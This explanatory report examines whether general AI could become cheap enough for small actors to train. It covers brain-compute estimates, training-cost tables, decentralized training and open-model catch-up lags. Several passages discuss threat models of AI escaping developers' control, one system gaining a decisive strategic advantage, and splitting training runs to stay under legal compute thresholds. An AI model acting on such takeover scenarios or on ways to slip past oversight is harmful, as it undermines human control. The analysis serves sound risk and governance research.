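# If general AI could be trained cheaply: small developers, misuse and alignment

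## What is being imagined, and what would have to be true?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is a hypothetical AI that could learn and do almost any intellectual task a capable human can, including long projects without help. Most people who plan for it assume that a few large companies or governments will build it first, because training the strongest AI systems today takes data centers that hardly anyone else can afford. Some researchers instead expect someone to find a far more efficient way for machines to learn, perhaps one like the brain's. Small actors could then train a general AI of their own. A small actor here means a person, small lab, company or criminal group with at most a modest cluster of computers and no state backing.

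Researchers worry that a person might use the AI to hurt others (misuse) or that the AI might act against its developer's wishes (loss of control). Nobody has demonstrated an algorithm that can train general AI cheaply, and whether one exists is disputed.

### What training costs, and what a better algorithm would change

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of data and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the model's errors. Running the model means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. A developer pays to train a model once, up front, and each use costs little by comparison.

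Training compute is the total arithmetic done to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. GPT-4, a large language model (a system trained mainly to predict text) that OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure that *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) takes from the research group Epoch AI. A chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 600 years to do that many, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. The largest training runs since then have used considerably more compute. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that a run with ten times GPT-4's compute might cost billions of dollars.

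Better algorithms have been lowering these totals for years. Kembery notes that the compute needed to reach one fixed score in image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Such gains let more actors reach a given capability (the access effect), but they also let every actor, including the largest, get more out of the compute it already has (the performance effect). Small actors could therefore stay far behind the leading companies forever and still matter, provided they can afford to reach the level at which an AI becomes general and dangerous.

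A large enough fall in training costs would also undo much of how governments hope to oversee AI. Kembery calls the present arrangement "Big Compute", in which few organizations can train a leading model, regulators can roughly forecast what a model will do from the size of its training run, and inspectors can find and count the chips because they are physical objects. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold for this reason. If someone could train a general AI on a few graphics cards, it would fall below the threshold.

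### From one basement to many

The oldest version of the idea involves a single small team. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, debated it from 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson. According to a summary reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he expected a "fast, local increase in capability", over weeks or hours, that would leave one AI far smarter than anything else. In a later debate at the trading firm Jane Street, published as the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky described a "brain in a box in a basement" team that finds a few key insights into intelligence, builds an AI on them, and lets the AI absorb what it needs from the internet. He guessed that about ten insights were missing, each the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality, and admitted that the number came from his impression of the textbooks. He wanted bright researchers with time to think,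 because he did not think extra staff or computers would supply the insights.

Hanson replied that minds get most of their power from content, meaning the many things they know and the routines they have learned, and only a little from clever architecture. He compared the basement AI to a new city in the desert that hardly anyone would move to, even though its roads were better placed than New York's. He also asked why one basement should beat all the others, since teams that share small improvements usually outperform a loner. But he conceded one case. If engineers learned to copy a human brain into software when computers were already cheap, the first to succeed could make a great many copies very fast, though he thought that order of events unlikely.

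Neither man's view matches what happened next especially well. Language models succeeded by absorbing vast amounts of human text, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content, but they did so with one fairly simple learning method and without the hand-coded knowledge he favored.

Yudkowsky's team also worked in secret, and at the debate he said that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private. He worried about one system that nobody could match, and Hanson objected that the world would have many teams like Yudkowsky's.

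Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, made the many teams the danger. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, considered scenarios in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She thought this particularly likely if:

- safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI;
- software, more than compute, is what limits AI progress;
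- the computing power that individuals can afford rises fast, and today's methods lead more directly to unsafe AGI than to safe AGI;
- developers cannot stop their software from leaking for long, so that nobody gets far ahead, either because their information security is poor or because rivals will resort to extortion and the like to make researchers talk.

She added a related scenario in which someone builds safe AGI first, but it cannot defend well enough against the unsafe AGIs that soon follow.

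Bergal presented these as circumstances that would make the scenario more likely, not as strict requirements, and she asked readers whether it deserved attention at all. She drew her reasons from machine learning as of March 2020, when large organizations made most of the progress, smaller teams soon reproduced their results with far fewer resources, and ideas spread quickly through open publication, which companies needed in order to recruit. Her claim that software is the main limit now looks the weakest, since four years later Kembery described an industry organized around huge data centers. The condition about secrecy does not depend on that claim and is largely unaffected.

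None of Bergal's conditions requires a new kind of algorithm, and better hardware alone could be enough. *Is the cat out of the bag* describes how a few more decades of growth in computing power could make even the crudest and least steerable approach to AGI affordable, so that "eventually anyone could practically blunder into creating their own", regardless of who built AGI first.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, revived the idea of a cheap algorithm in 2025. He expects brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI whose learning algorithms resemble the human brain's. Yudkowsky, by contrast, told the Jane Street audience that the human brain was a terrible design and that nobody should want to build anything like it. Byrnes thinks that training a brain-like AGI will take something like a single gaming graphics card. Once people know the method, he expects tens of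 thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans in essentially every domain.

### Does it take a new kind of algorithm?

Byrnes believes that language models will never become AGI, whatever further training or tools people add, though he says his essay won't argue for this. He does argue that a better algorithm must exist, because human brains already run one. The human genome is small, so the brain's basic design has to be fairly simple, and that one design, unmodified, produced farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex learns, but no simulation based on them does anything impressive. On his account, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human writing, which brings quick results but limits them to roughly what humans already know. He points to deaf children in Nicaragua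 who created a grammatical language without having one around them, whereas a language model trained on no language would produce none.

The brain is good evidence that general learning is physically possible with a modest blueprint. It is weaker evidence that engineers will find the blueprint soon, and it doesn't show whether today's models already use something close to it. One commenter under the essay cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also points out that several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models, match but don't clearly beat its performance. This suggests that scale matters more than the choice of algorithm.

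A commenter whom the thread calls Ryan raises a longer objection. He grants that a new paradigm may come, but he expects a weak and inefficient version first, which developers would combine with language models and run on very large clusters. He thinks somebody with a big cluster would have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He adds that language models also have a simple core, one that a 30-page guide could convey, and they still took years of work. Byrnes answers that mixing in imitation would hinder the new kind of learner, and that its early versions would do nothing impressive that language models could not already do. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether half of the brain's algorithm is useful. Another commenter thinks it should be, since evolution had to find the algorithm in steps,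 each of which had to be useful.

Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. (Alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior match what its developers, or people in general, intend.) AI researchers at large seemed more skeptical in March 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 of them and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to reach AGI (Voss 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). In 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of machine reasoning, said that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Doubting scaling is still far from agreeing with Byrnes, because someone can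 think that language models need several more ideas and also that the result will need a data center.

In 2026 the evidence shifted in favor of language models. Byrnes had used the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as his example of a problem that stays unsolved despite a large reward. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the original ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed successful independent technical checks by 27 November. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, had not yet recognized the problem as solved. After a run of such results Shane Legg, a co-founder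 of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. He is well placed to judge, though his company builds these systems.

The proof is evidence against Byrnes's forecast that language models would remain a mundane aid to researchers, like a code editor. It does not refute his claim about AGI, because his test is whether an AI could conceive a business, found it and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. In the recent results, people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). A machine can also automatically check whether each step is right in mathematics, which it cannot do in business.

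For cheap general AI, who is right in this dispute mostly affects the order of events. If Byrnes is right, the cheap algorithm arrives before any general AI exists, perhaps in 5 to 25 years by his loose guess. If his critics are right, large developers reach general AI first. Small actors get it later, as training becomes cheaper or as the large developers' systems discover something more efficient, and by then defenders would have general AI too.

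### The chain of conditions

Even if the efficient algorithm exists, several other things must be true before small actors can do great harm with an AI they trained themselves.

The algorithm has to need little compute. A method can outperform language models and still need a large cluster, and Ryan expects this of the algorithm's early versions.

The cheap training method would have to become known. A company that found it would have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret, and Yudkowsky's team had other reasons for silence. Byrnes doubts that silence would last, because he sees the relevant work being done by researchers who experiment with small models and post their papers and code openly.

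An actor or AI with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all competitors if it chose to, could prevent others from training anything. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of capable actors, but he also thinks it would be hard to keep the first superintelligence from getting such an advantage. If that system used it, most of those actors would never train their own AI. Many independent developers could therefore exist only if the first mover were slower, weaker or more restrained than the one he considers likely.

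Finally, the algorithm has to reach people who will misuse it or lose control of it. Misuse requires intent, but loss of control requires only a developer who is careless or has no workable method of alignment. Bergal's gap in difficulty between building safe and unsafe AGI therefore matters most at this step.

The probability that all the conditions hold is the probability that the algorithm exists, times the probability that it is cheap to train given that it exists, and so on through the remaining conditions. Five conditions at 80% each give about 33%, and at 50% each they give about 3%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the examples only show how quickly moderate doubts compound. Estimating each one in isolation would be a mistake, because a simple algorithm is both more likely to be cheap to train and easier to leak, so evidence for simplicity raises several of the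 probabilities at once.

### Training a model and running someone else's

Small actors can already run strong AI without training it by using open-weight models, which are trained models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Kembery treats open-weight models and models that are cheap to train as separate routes by which AI spreads. The difference matters for policy because each open-weight model comes from a single developer that paid for the training, could test the result and chose to release it. Once the parameters are public, users can alter the model and nobody can recall it, but a government can find and regulate the developer that released it.

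With a cheap training algorithm there is no such decision to influence. Each developer starts from scratch and chooses what the AI learns, what it aims at, and whether to apply an alignment method. The spread of open-weight models therefore shows how fast people take up a system that somebody else has trained, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they could train a general one. In the future Byrnes describes, almost anyone who could run a general AI could also train one, because he expects the same gaming card to be enough for both.

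## How little compute could be enough, and how many people could pay for it?

Byrnes reached his estimate of a single gaming card by comparing computer chips with the human brain. He multiplied an estimate of how much arithmetic the brain does each second, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), by an estimate of how many seconds a person needs to grow up and learn a profession. This gives a training total in FLOP.

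### The brain's arithmetic

For the first estimate Byrnes starts from work by Joe Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher and consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, looked for a computing budget big enough to do any mental task that a brain can do. The method he trusts most counts the signals between brain cells. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across connections called synapses. In his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), the calculation runs as follows:

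1. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. A neuron spikes somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses each second.
3. A simple model of what a spike does to the next neuron needs about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case the simple model leaves out something important.
4. Multiplying gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which he thinks plausibly covers learning as well.

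Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. He also tried scaling up from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. An old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain, while recent neural-network models of retinal cells imply 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith puts little weight on either range. The retina is one of the better-understood parts of the nervous system, so such a wide gap is a reason to be cautious about the other figures too. He adds that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

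His range is also an estimate of how much compute would be enough, and the minimum may be far lower. He compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better engineer might use fewer.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) takes the low end of Carlsmith's inputs, 10^14 synapses and 1 FLOP per spike, and arrives at 10^14 FLOP/s as a "very conservative upper bound". The RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia released in 2022, can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a PC with one such card could run an AGI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once engineers had spent a few years refining the algorithm.

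Byrnes calls the bound conservative because engineers would write the brain's algorithm directly, without simulating the neurons that carry it out. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them would take vastly longer. Byrnes thinks the direct route might reduce the compute needed by another factor of 100, a number that matters a good deal but that he says he isn't justifying.

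Other estimates are much higher. In early 2023, the median forecast of 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AI at human parity, five years after the first such AI. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, replied to Byrnes with an estimate a thousand times as large, which would put the brain at about 10^17 FLOP/s.

### From running a brain to training one

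Training today's AI systems can take far more compute than running them. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, extrapolated from language models and suggested that training a future AI might take several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year. The comparable ratio for a human engineer is about 20, since raising one takes about 20 years.

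Cheap training depends on this ratio even more than on the brain's FLOP/s. At Karnofsky's ratio, an AI that runs on a single gaming card would take around 10^30 FLOP to train, about 50,000 times what GPT-4 took. Byrnes has little explanation for the gap and mostly attributes it to the algorithms being different. Some people argue that a brain of our size would ideally learn for millions of years, and that humans evolved to learn for less time because early humans died long before that. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap.

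Suppose the human ratio does carry over. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s performs roughly 10^23 FLOP by age 30. Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 10^24 FLOP, and the top of his range, 10^17 FLOP/s, gives 10^26, five times the compute used to train GPT-4.

Byrnes's statements imply different totals. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects training to take "1000× less" compute than language models used in 2022. He measures that against GPT-4, so the total is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He also says one gaming card could do the job in many months, and a 4090 at full speed does only 10^21 FLOP in about four and a half months. That smaller total is a hundredth of a human upbringing at 10^14 FLOP/s, so reaching it would take something like the factor of 100 that he left unjustified. In practice he expects developers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia data-center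 cards that are each about three times as fast as a 4090 at the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training. In two weeks, ten H100s would do roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, based on the 4090 speed given above, which falls between the two totals.

At an estimated 10^14 operations per second for the brain, training GPT-4 took about 200 human lifetimes of compute, yet GPT-4 was not a general AI. Byrnes concludes that language models use the wrong algorithm. The same result could equally mean that the brain does far more useful arithmetic than he thinks.

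A lifetime count also leaves out the design that evolution gave the newborn brain, which some researchers regard as the product of training over millions of lifetimes. Byrnes thinks this design amounts to some architecture and settings that a small team could find by trial and error. If he is wrong, someone will have to pay for a long search, perhaps for thousands of failed training runs. But the search would only have to be done once, and anybody who copied the finished design would pay for a single run. The cost of the search would therefore limit who could discover the algorithm more than how many people could use it afterwards.

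### The price of a training run

A 4090 running at its peak for two weeks, about 1.2 million seconds, does almost exactly 10^20 FLOP. Dividing a training total by 10^20 gives the number of cards needed to finish in two weeks. Real training runs are well below peak speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the last column is based on a third of the peak. The prices are based on $0.50 per card per hour, around the middle of what online marketplaces have charged for a 4090.

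| Training total (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | 4090s for two weeks, at peak | Cost at peak | Cost at a third of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | One gaming card for four to five months | 10 | $1,700 | $5,000 |
| 2 × 10^22 | A thousandth of GPT-4 | 200 | $34,000 | $100,000 |
| 10^23 | 10^14 FLOP/s for 30 years | 1,000 | $170,000 | $500,000 |
| 10^24 | 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years | 10,000 | $1.7 million | $5 million |
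| 10^26 | 10^17 FLOP/s for 30 years | 1 million | $170 million | $500 million |

A developer doing the larger runs would use data-center cards, because nobody could rent a million 4090s. That shouldn't change the costs by more than a factor of a few. The figures cover one successful run by someone who already has a working algorithm. Whoever finds the algorithm will also have to pay for salaries and failed attempts.

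The prices will probably fall. The amount of arithmetic a dollar buys has recently doubled roughly every two and a half years. If that continues, each run will cost a sixteenth as much in ten years. If Byrnes's algorithm takes that long to arrive, the 10^24 run might then cost less than the 10^23 run does now.

### Memory, bandwidth and sparse connections

The table is based on the assumption that a gaming card is good at the kind of arithmetic a brain does. Several people disputed this in replies to Byrnes's hardware post.

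A graphics card reaches its peak speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, meaning that most possible links between neurons don't exist, so a card that treats them as a full table spends most of its effort multiplying by zero. One person estimated in a reply that imitating the brain this way would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. He also thought the real limit would be memory bandwidth, the speed at which a card can read its own memory. A 4090 reads about 10^12 bytes a second, and he thought a model with 10^14 synapses would need about 10^14 bytes a second, so running one AGI would take about a hundred cards.

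A computer engineer who works on AI chips worried about the amount of memory needed. He counted 68 billion neurons with a thousand connections each and one byte per connection, which comes to 68 terabytes. That would take about 960 data-center cards, which he priced at $24 million, not counting other equipment. A small actor could rent them for much less. Jacob Cannell, whose criticism Byrnes discusses in the post, also estimates that training would take about a thousand cards because of memory.

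Byrnes answers that storing one number per synapse is unnecessary. He estimates that an adult brain holds only about 10 gigabytes of learned information, partly by comparing what people know with what a compressed language model stores. As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes. A 4090 could read all of that a hundred times a second. He thinks the rest of the brain's synapses do calculations, and that a chip could replace them with something more compact. The engineer conceded that the requirement was probably below 68 terabytes, but still didn't think a 4090 would be enough.

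In June 2024 Byrnes corrected part of this argument. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew some 9,000 books nearly word for word. Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, about four times what a 4090's memory holds. He also accepted that a system may need far more capacity while it is learning than it needs to store the result, because it has to keep track of many half-formed guesses that mostly turn out to be wrong. He thinks this matters less than 1% of the time and did not change his probabilities. The correction is a bigger problem for his claim about training than for his claim about running a finished AGI, because a system trained from scratch still has everything to learn.

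If the bandwidth objection is right, every cost in the table rises about a hundredfold. The 10^21 run would then cost $500,000, and the 10^23 run $50 million. Byrnes's biggest worry, however, is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses to save compute and make up for it with brute force.

### How many could pay

Byrnes does not show how he got from cheap training to tens of thousands of actors. The table allows a rough check.

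At $5,000, the main limit would be skill, not money. Apparently 130,000 RTX 4090s had been sold by early 2023, most of them to gamers, and tens of millions of people could afford to rent ten cards for a few weeks. My guess is that a million people could get published training code to work. If so, "tens of thousands" is too low for the number able to do it, but might be about right for the number who would bother.

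His figure looks reasonable for a cost between $100,000 and $500,000. The consultancy Capgemini counted more than 200,000 people with over $30 million to invest in 2024, and many more companies, universities and funded start-ups could find half a million dollars for something this valuable. Fewer of them employ people who can keep thousands of cards working together, so probably between several thousand and a few tens of thousands have both the money and the staff.

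If a training run cost $5 million, many could still pay for it, but it would take a cluster of about 30,000 gaming cards or 10,000 data-center cards. Perhaps a few thousand organizations could manage this. Most would be established companies or parts of governments, which inspectors can at least find. At $500 million, a few dozen organizations might manage it.

These counts are for one human-level AI, but Byrnes was writing about superintelligence. Ryan, the critic who expects an inefficient version first, estimates from the game-playing program AlphaZero that reaching a strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times as much compute as reaching a skilled human level. If the same were true of general AI, the $500,000 run would cost $15 million to $150 million. Byrnes replies to this sort of argument that a developer could make many copies of a human-level system, run them fast and let them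 share what they learn, which would need more chips but not a longer training run.

Byrnes's estimate of tens of thousands of capable actors is therefore reasonable if the total compute needed is around 10^23 or below and gaming cards handle the work about as well as he thinks. If the total is ten times higher, there are perhaps a tenth as many capable actors, and if the bandwidth objection is also correct, only large companies and states are capable. The performance effect would still favor the largest companies at any of these prices.

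### What small models have managed so far

Computers can learn some narrow skills with very little compute. Byrnes thinks a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess better than any human. By comparison, a honeybee's brain has about a billion synapses. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out in 2018 that people used to think chess took all of a person's intelligence. He thought we might be similarly overestimating how much brain science takes, though it clearly takes more than chess.

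The most striking recent results are on ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzle test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In 2025, *Less is More*, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model. It has 7 million parameters, about 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The network drafts an answer, then passes the draft back through the same two layers up to 16 times to improve it. It solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the test and 8% in the harder second version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got 40% and 6% on unpublished puzzles. Several large language models of the time did worse, though newer ones now score far higher.

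An earlier model of the same kind, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model from the start-up Sapient Intelligence, had 27 million parameters and reported scores of 40% and 5%. Its developers said the brain had inspired its design, in which a slow module directs a fast one. When the ARC Prize Foundation analysed the model, it found that this hierarchy contributed little and that most of the gain came from repeatedly refining the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that copying the brain reduces the compute needed for learning.

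These scores probably won't carry over to general AI. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the model on the worked examples from the test puzzles, along with about a thousand altered versions of each, such as recolored or rotated copies. The model also learns a separate label for every puzzle, so it needs more training for each new one. It can't read an instruction or produce anything except a grid. Even for this narrow task, training took about three days on four H100s, which do roughly the work of 12 gaming cards. That is about a quarter of what the smallest budget in the table allows for an entire general AI.

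It would be much better evidence if one small learner picked up unrelated skills one after another, say a language, then a game, then how to use a tool, without its developers building a new training set for each. Nobody has shown this at anything near human level.

### Pooling scattered cards

People who can't afford a cluster might combine the computers they already have. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed from decentralized training, which are often confused. In distributed training, one company spreads a training run over several of its data centers. In decentralized training, many volunteers or small firms contribute computers over the internet, and nobody is in charge.

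Pooling chips in different places used to be impractical because the chips in a training run had to exchange updates constantly over very fast cables. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for a while between updates, which can cut communication by a factor of up to 500. Two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips spread over several continents and connected by ordinary internet links. In one of these runs, the groups synchronized once every 38 minutes. The models did worse than others of the same size, and Kryś and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether that gap will close. They also note that no existing system is fully decentralized.

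For scale, Kryś and colleagues cite Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it had 280,000 graphics cards and passed 10^18 FLOP/s. Two weeks at that speed would total about 10^24 FLOP, as much as the $5 million run in the table. They warn against assuming that AI training could reach this figure, because it is a very different workload and the cards would lose much of their speed. They leave open how large a pooled run could be.

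Even so, pooling probably adds few actors who could train general AI. If training takes 10^21 FLOP, ten cards are enough, so nobody needs to pool. If it takes 10^24, a pool needs tens of thousands of cards, and there are only enough volunteers for a handful of such projects at once. A group that means harm would also have trouble recruiting thousands of strangers unnoticed. Pooling makes the most difference around 10^23, where an online community of a few thousand gamers could do a run that none of them could pay for alone.

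Decentralized training makes more difference to oversight. A developer can use the same methods to divide a large run among several cloud providers, each of which sees only a modest job, and Kryś and colleagues think this makes it easier to stay under a legal compute threshold. A fully decentralized run would also have no single operator whom a government could order to stop. Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because those companies can use any method that works for volunteers, and with far more chips.

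## How fast do new machine-learning methods reach other developers?

The number of small actors who could train a general AI depends partly on how quickly the method spreads, since someone who can afford a training run still needs to know the algorithm. The closest measure researchers have is the catch-up lag, the time between the first system to reach a capability and the first follower to match it. For language models, the lag has recently been between two and ten months. Nearly all the followers were large companies, so these figures are only indirect evidence of how quickly a cheap method would reach hobbyists.

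### How know-how gets out

Developers pick up each other's methods in five main ways:

- Publication. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and almost every language model since has used it. Many papers come with code. Companies have become less open, though, and OpenAI disclosed neither the size of GPT-4 nor how it trained the model.
- Staff moves. People who change jobs take with them things nobody wrote down, such as which settings fail. Several authors of the GPT-3 paper left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. A year later they were publishing research on a 52-billion-parameter model of their own.
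- Leaks and theft. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and somebody posted the parameters online about a week later. The same year a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's designs, as the New York Times later reported.
- Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) describes a widespread belief that Chinese labs owe much of their progress to this, which several of them deny. The White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation in July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on a Japanese technology site.
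- Independent discovery. Researchers read the same papers and run into the same obstacles, so several teams often reach an idea at about the same time. A rival's success makes this more likely even if the rival explains nothing, because everyone else then knows the thing can be done.

A cheap training algorithm would reach other developers through papers and people, because these pass on the ability to build a system, while distillation and leaked parameters pass on only what a finished system can do.

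### Measured lags

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers and sells access to. Epoch AI scores both kinds on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The lag is the time since that date, averaged over the whole period. Epoch AI uses a lenient standard for catching up, which the open model meets if it wins in at least 5% of statistically resampled comparisons.

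Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a different index and counts the days from when a closed model first reached a score to when an open model matched it. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same, separately for each of 17 benchmarks. The questions in eight of these benchmarks are private, so developers can't easily train on them.

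Other measurements cover single skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on breaking into several simulated computer networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject, includes a test of how well models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

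| Published | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI: models that fit on one gaming card, against the best models of any kind | 6 to 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI: open against closed, general ability, from January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI: the same, from January 2026 | 4 months |
| About May 2026 | *How far behind are open models?*: public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
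| About May 2026 | *How far behind are open models?*: private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI: hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI: furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry: hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| December 2026 | Raschka: Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 175 days at release |

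The lag on private benchmarks is almost twice the lag on public ones. The WeirdML team suspects that developers of open models fail to filter test questions out of their training data, or train towards the tests on purpose. They think the gap on real work is probably even larger, because closed developers have more paying customers to learn from. Other errors can make the lag look longer than it is. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped its models reach each score early. Companies that host open models for testers also sometimes run them badly.

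Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the lag is probably too short. The lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Closed developers also sometimes have stronger unreleased models, which outsiders can't count.

It is hard to find a steady trend in the gap. The WeirdML team found that it was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that in hacking the gap has shrunk, after open models were 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025. It warned that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, the open model that did best in AISI's tests,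 to be significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest American models. In late November Tom's Hardware reported that the lag for Chinese models might grow to nine months, because the US had made it harder for them to rent chips and American companies had made distillation harder. About a week later, Raschka put the lag for Kimi, a Chinese model, at three months.

Benchmarks also don't measure whether people find a model useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark is informative only for a limited period, so one fixed set can't measure the gap between open and closed models over several years. They say nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that seemed to have nearly caught up in January 2025, but they think the open models of mid-2026 can do much of the coding that customers pay for.

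### How others copied GPT-3

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier's study for the research group Rethink Priorities, traces the spread of models similar to GPT-3. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in a May 2020 paper, but kept the parameters private and sold access to the model. The training run took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Google's sister company DeepMind trained Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, in November and December 2020 but published nothing about it for a year. Publication dates therefore put DeepMind 19 months behind OpenAI, when the actual gap was about seven months. The South Korean company Naver announced its own model in May 2021, followed by the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs in August and Microsoft and Nvidia in October. Most of these developers were doing their own research along the same lines, not trying to copy GPT-3 exactly.

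Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and published OPT-175B in May 2022, two years after OpenAI's paper. It relied on that paper, on software that others had published for splitting a model across many chips, and on 992 data-center chips that it used for about two months. At $2 per chip per hour, the chips cost around $3 million, before salaries and earlier attempts. The work was hard even with a published method, and hardware failures alone forced Meta's engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Meta also published the engineers' log.

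Cottier concluded that lack of access to compute held the followers back most, followed by lack of engineering expertise. The clearest case is EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on Discord in July 2020 and wanted to build an open GPT-3. They understood the GPT-3 paper about as soon as the companies did. In February 2022 they released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size, which they had trained on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. In June 2023 a start-up, MosaicML, released a model that was smaller than the original GPT-3 but, it said, performed better. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 60% of GPT-3's total.

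EleutherAI could probably have matched GPT-3 in 2020 if training it had taken only ten gaming graphics cards. Most of the obstacles that slowed its volunteers would not exist for an algorithm that is cheap to train.

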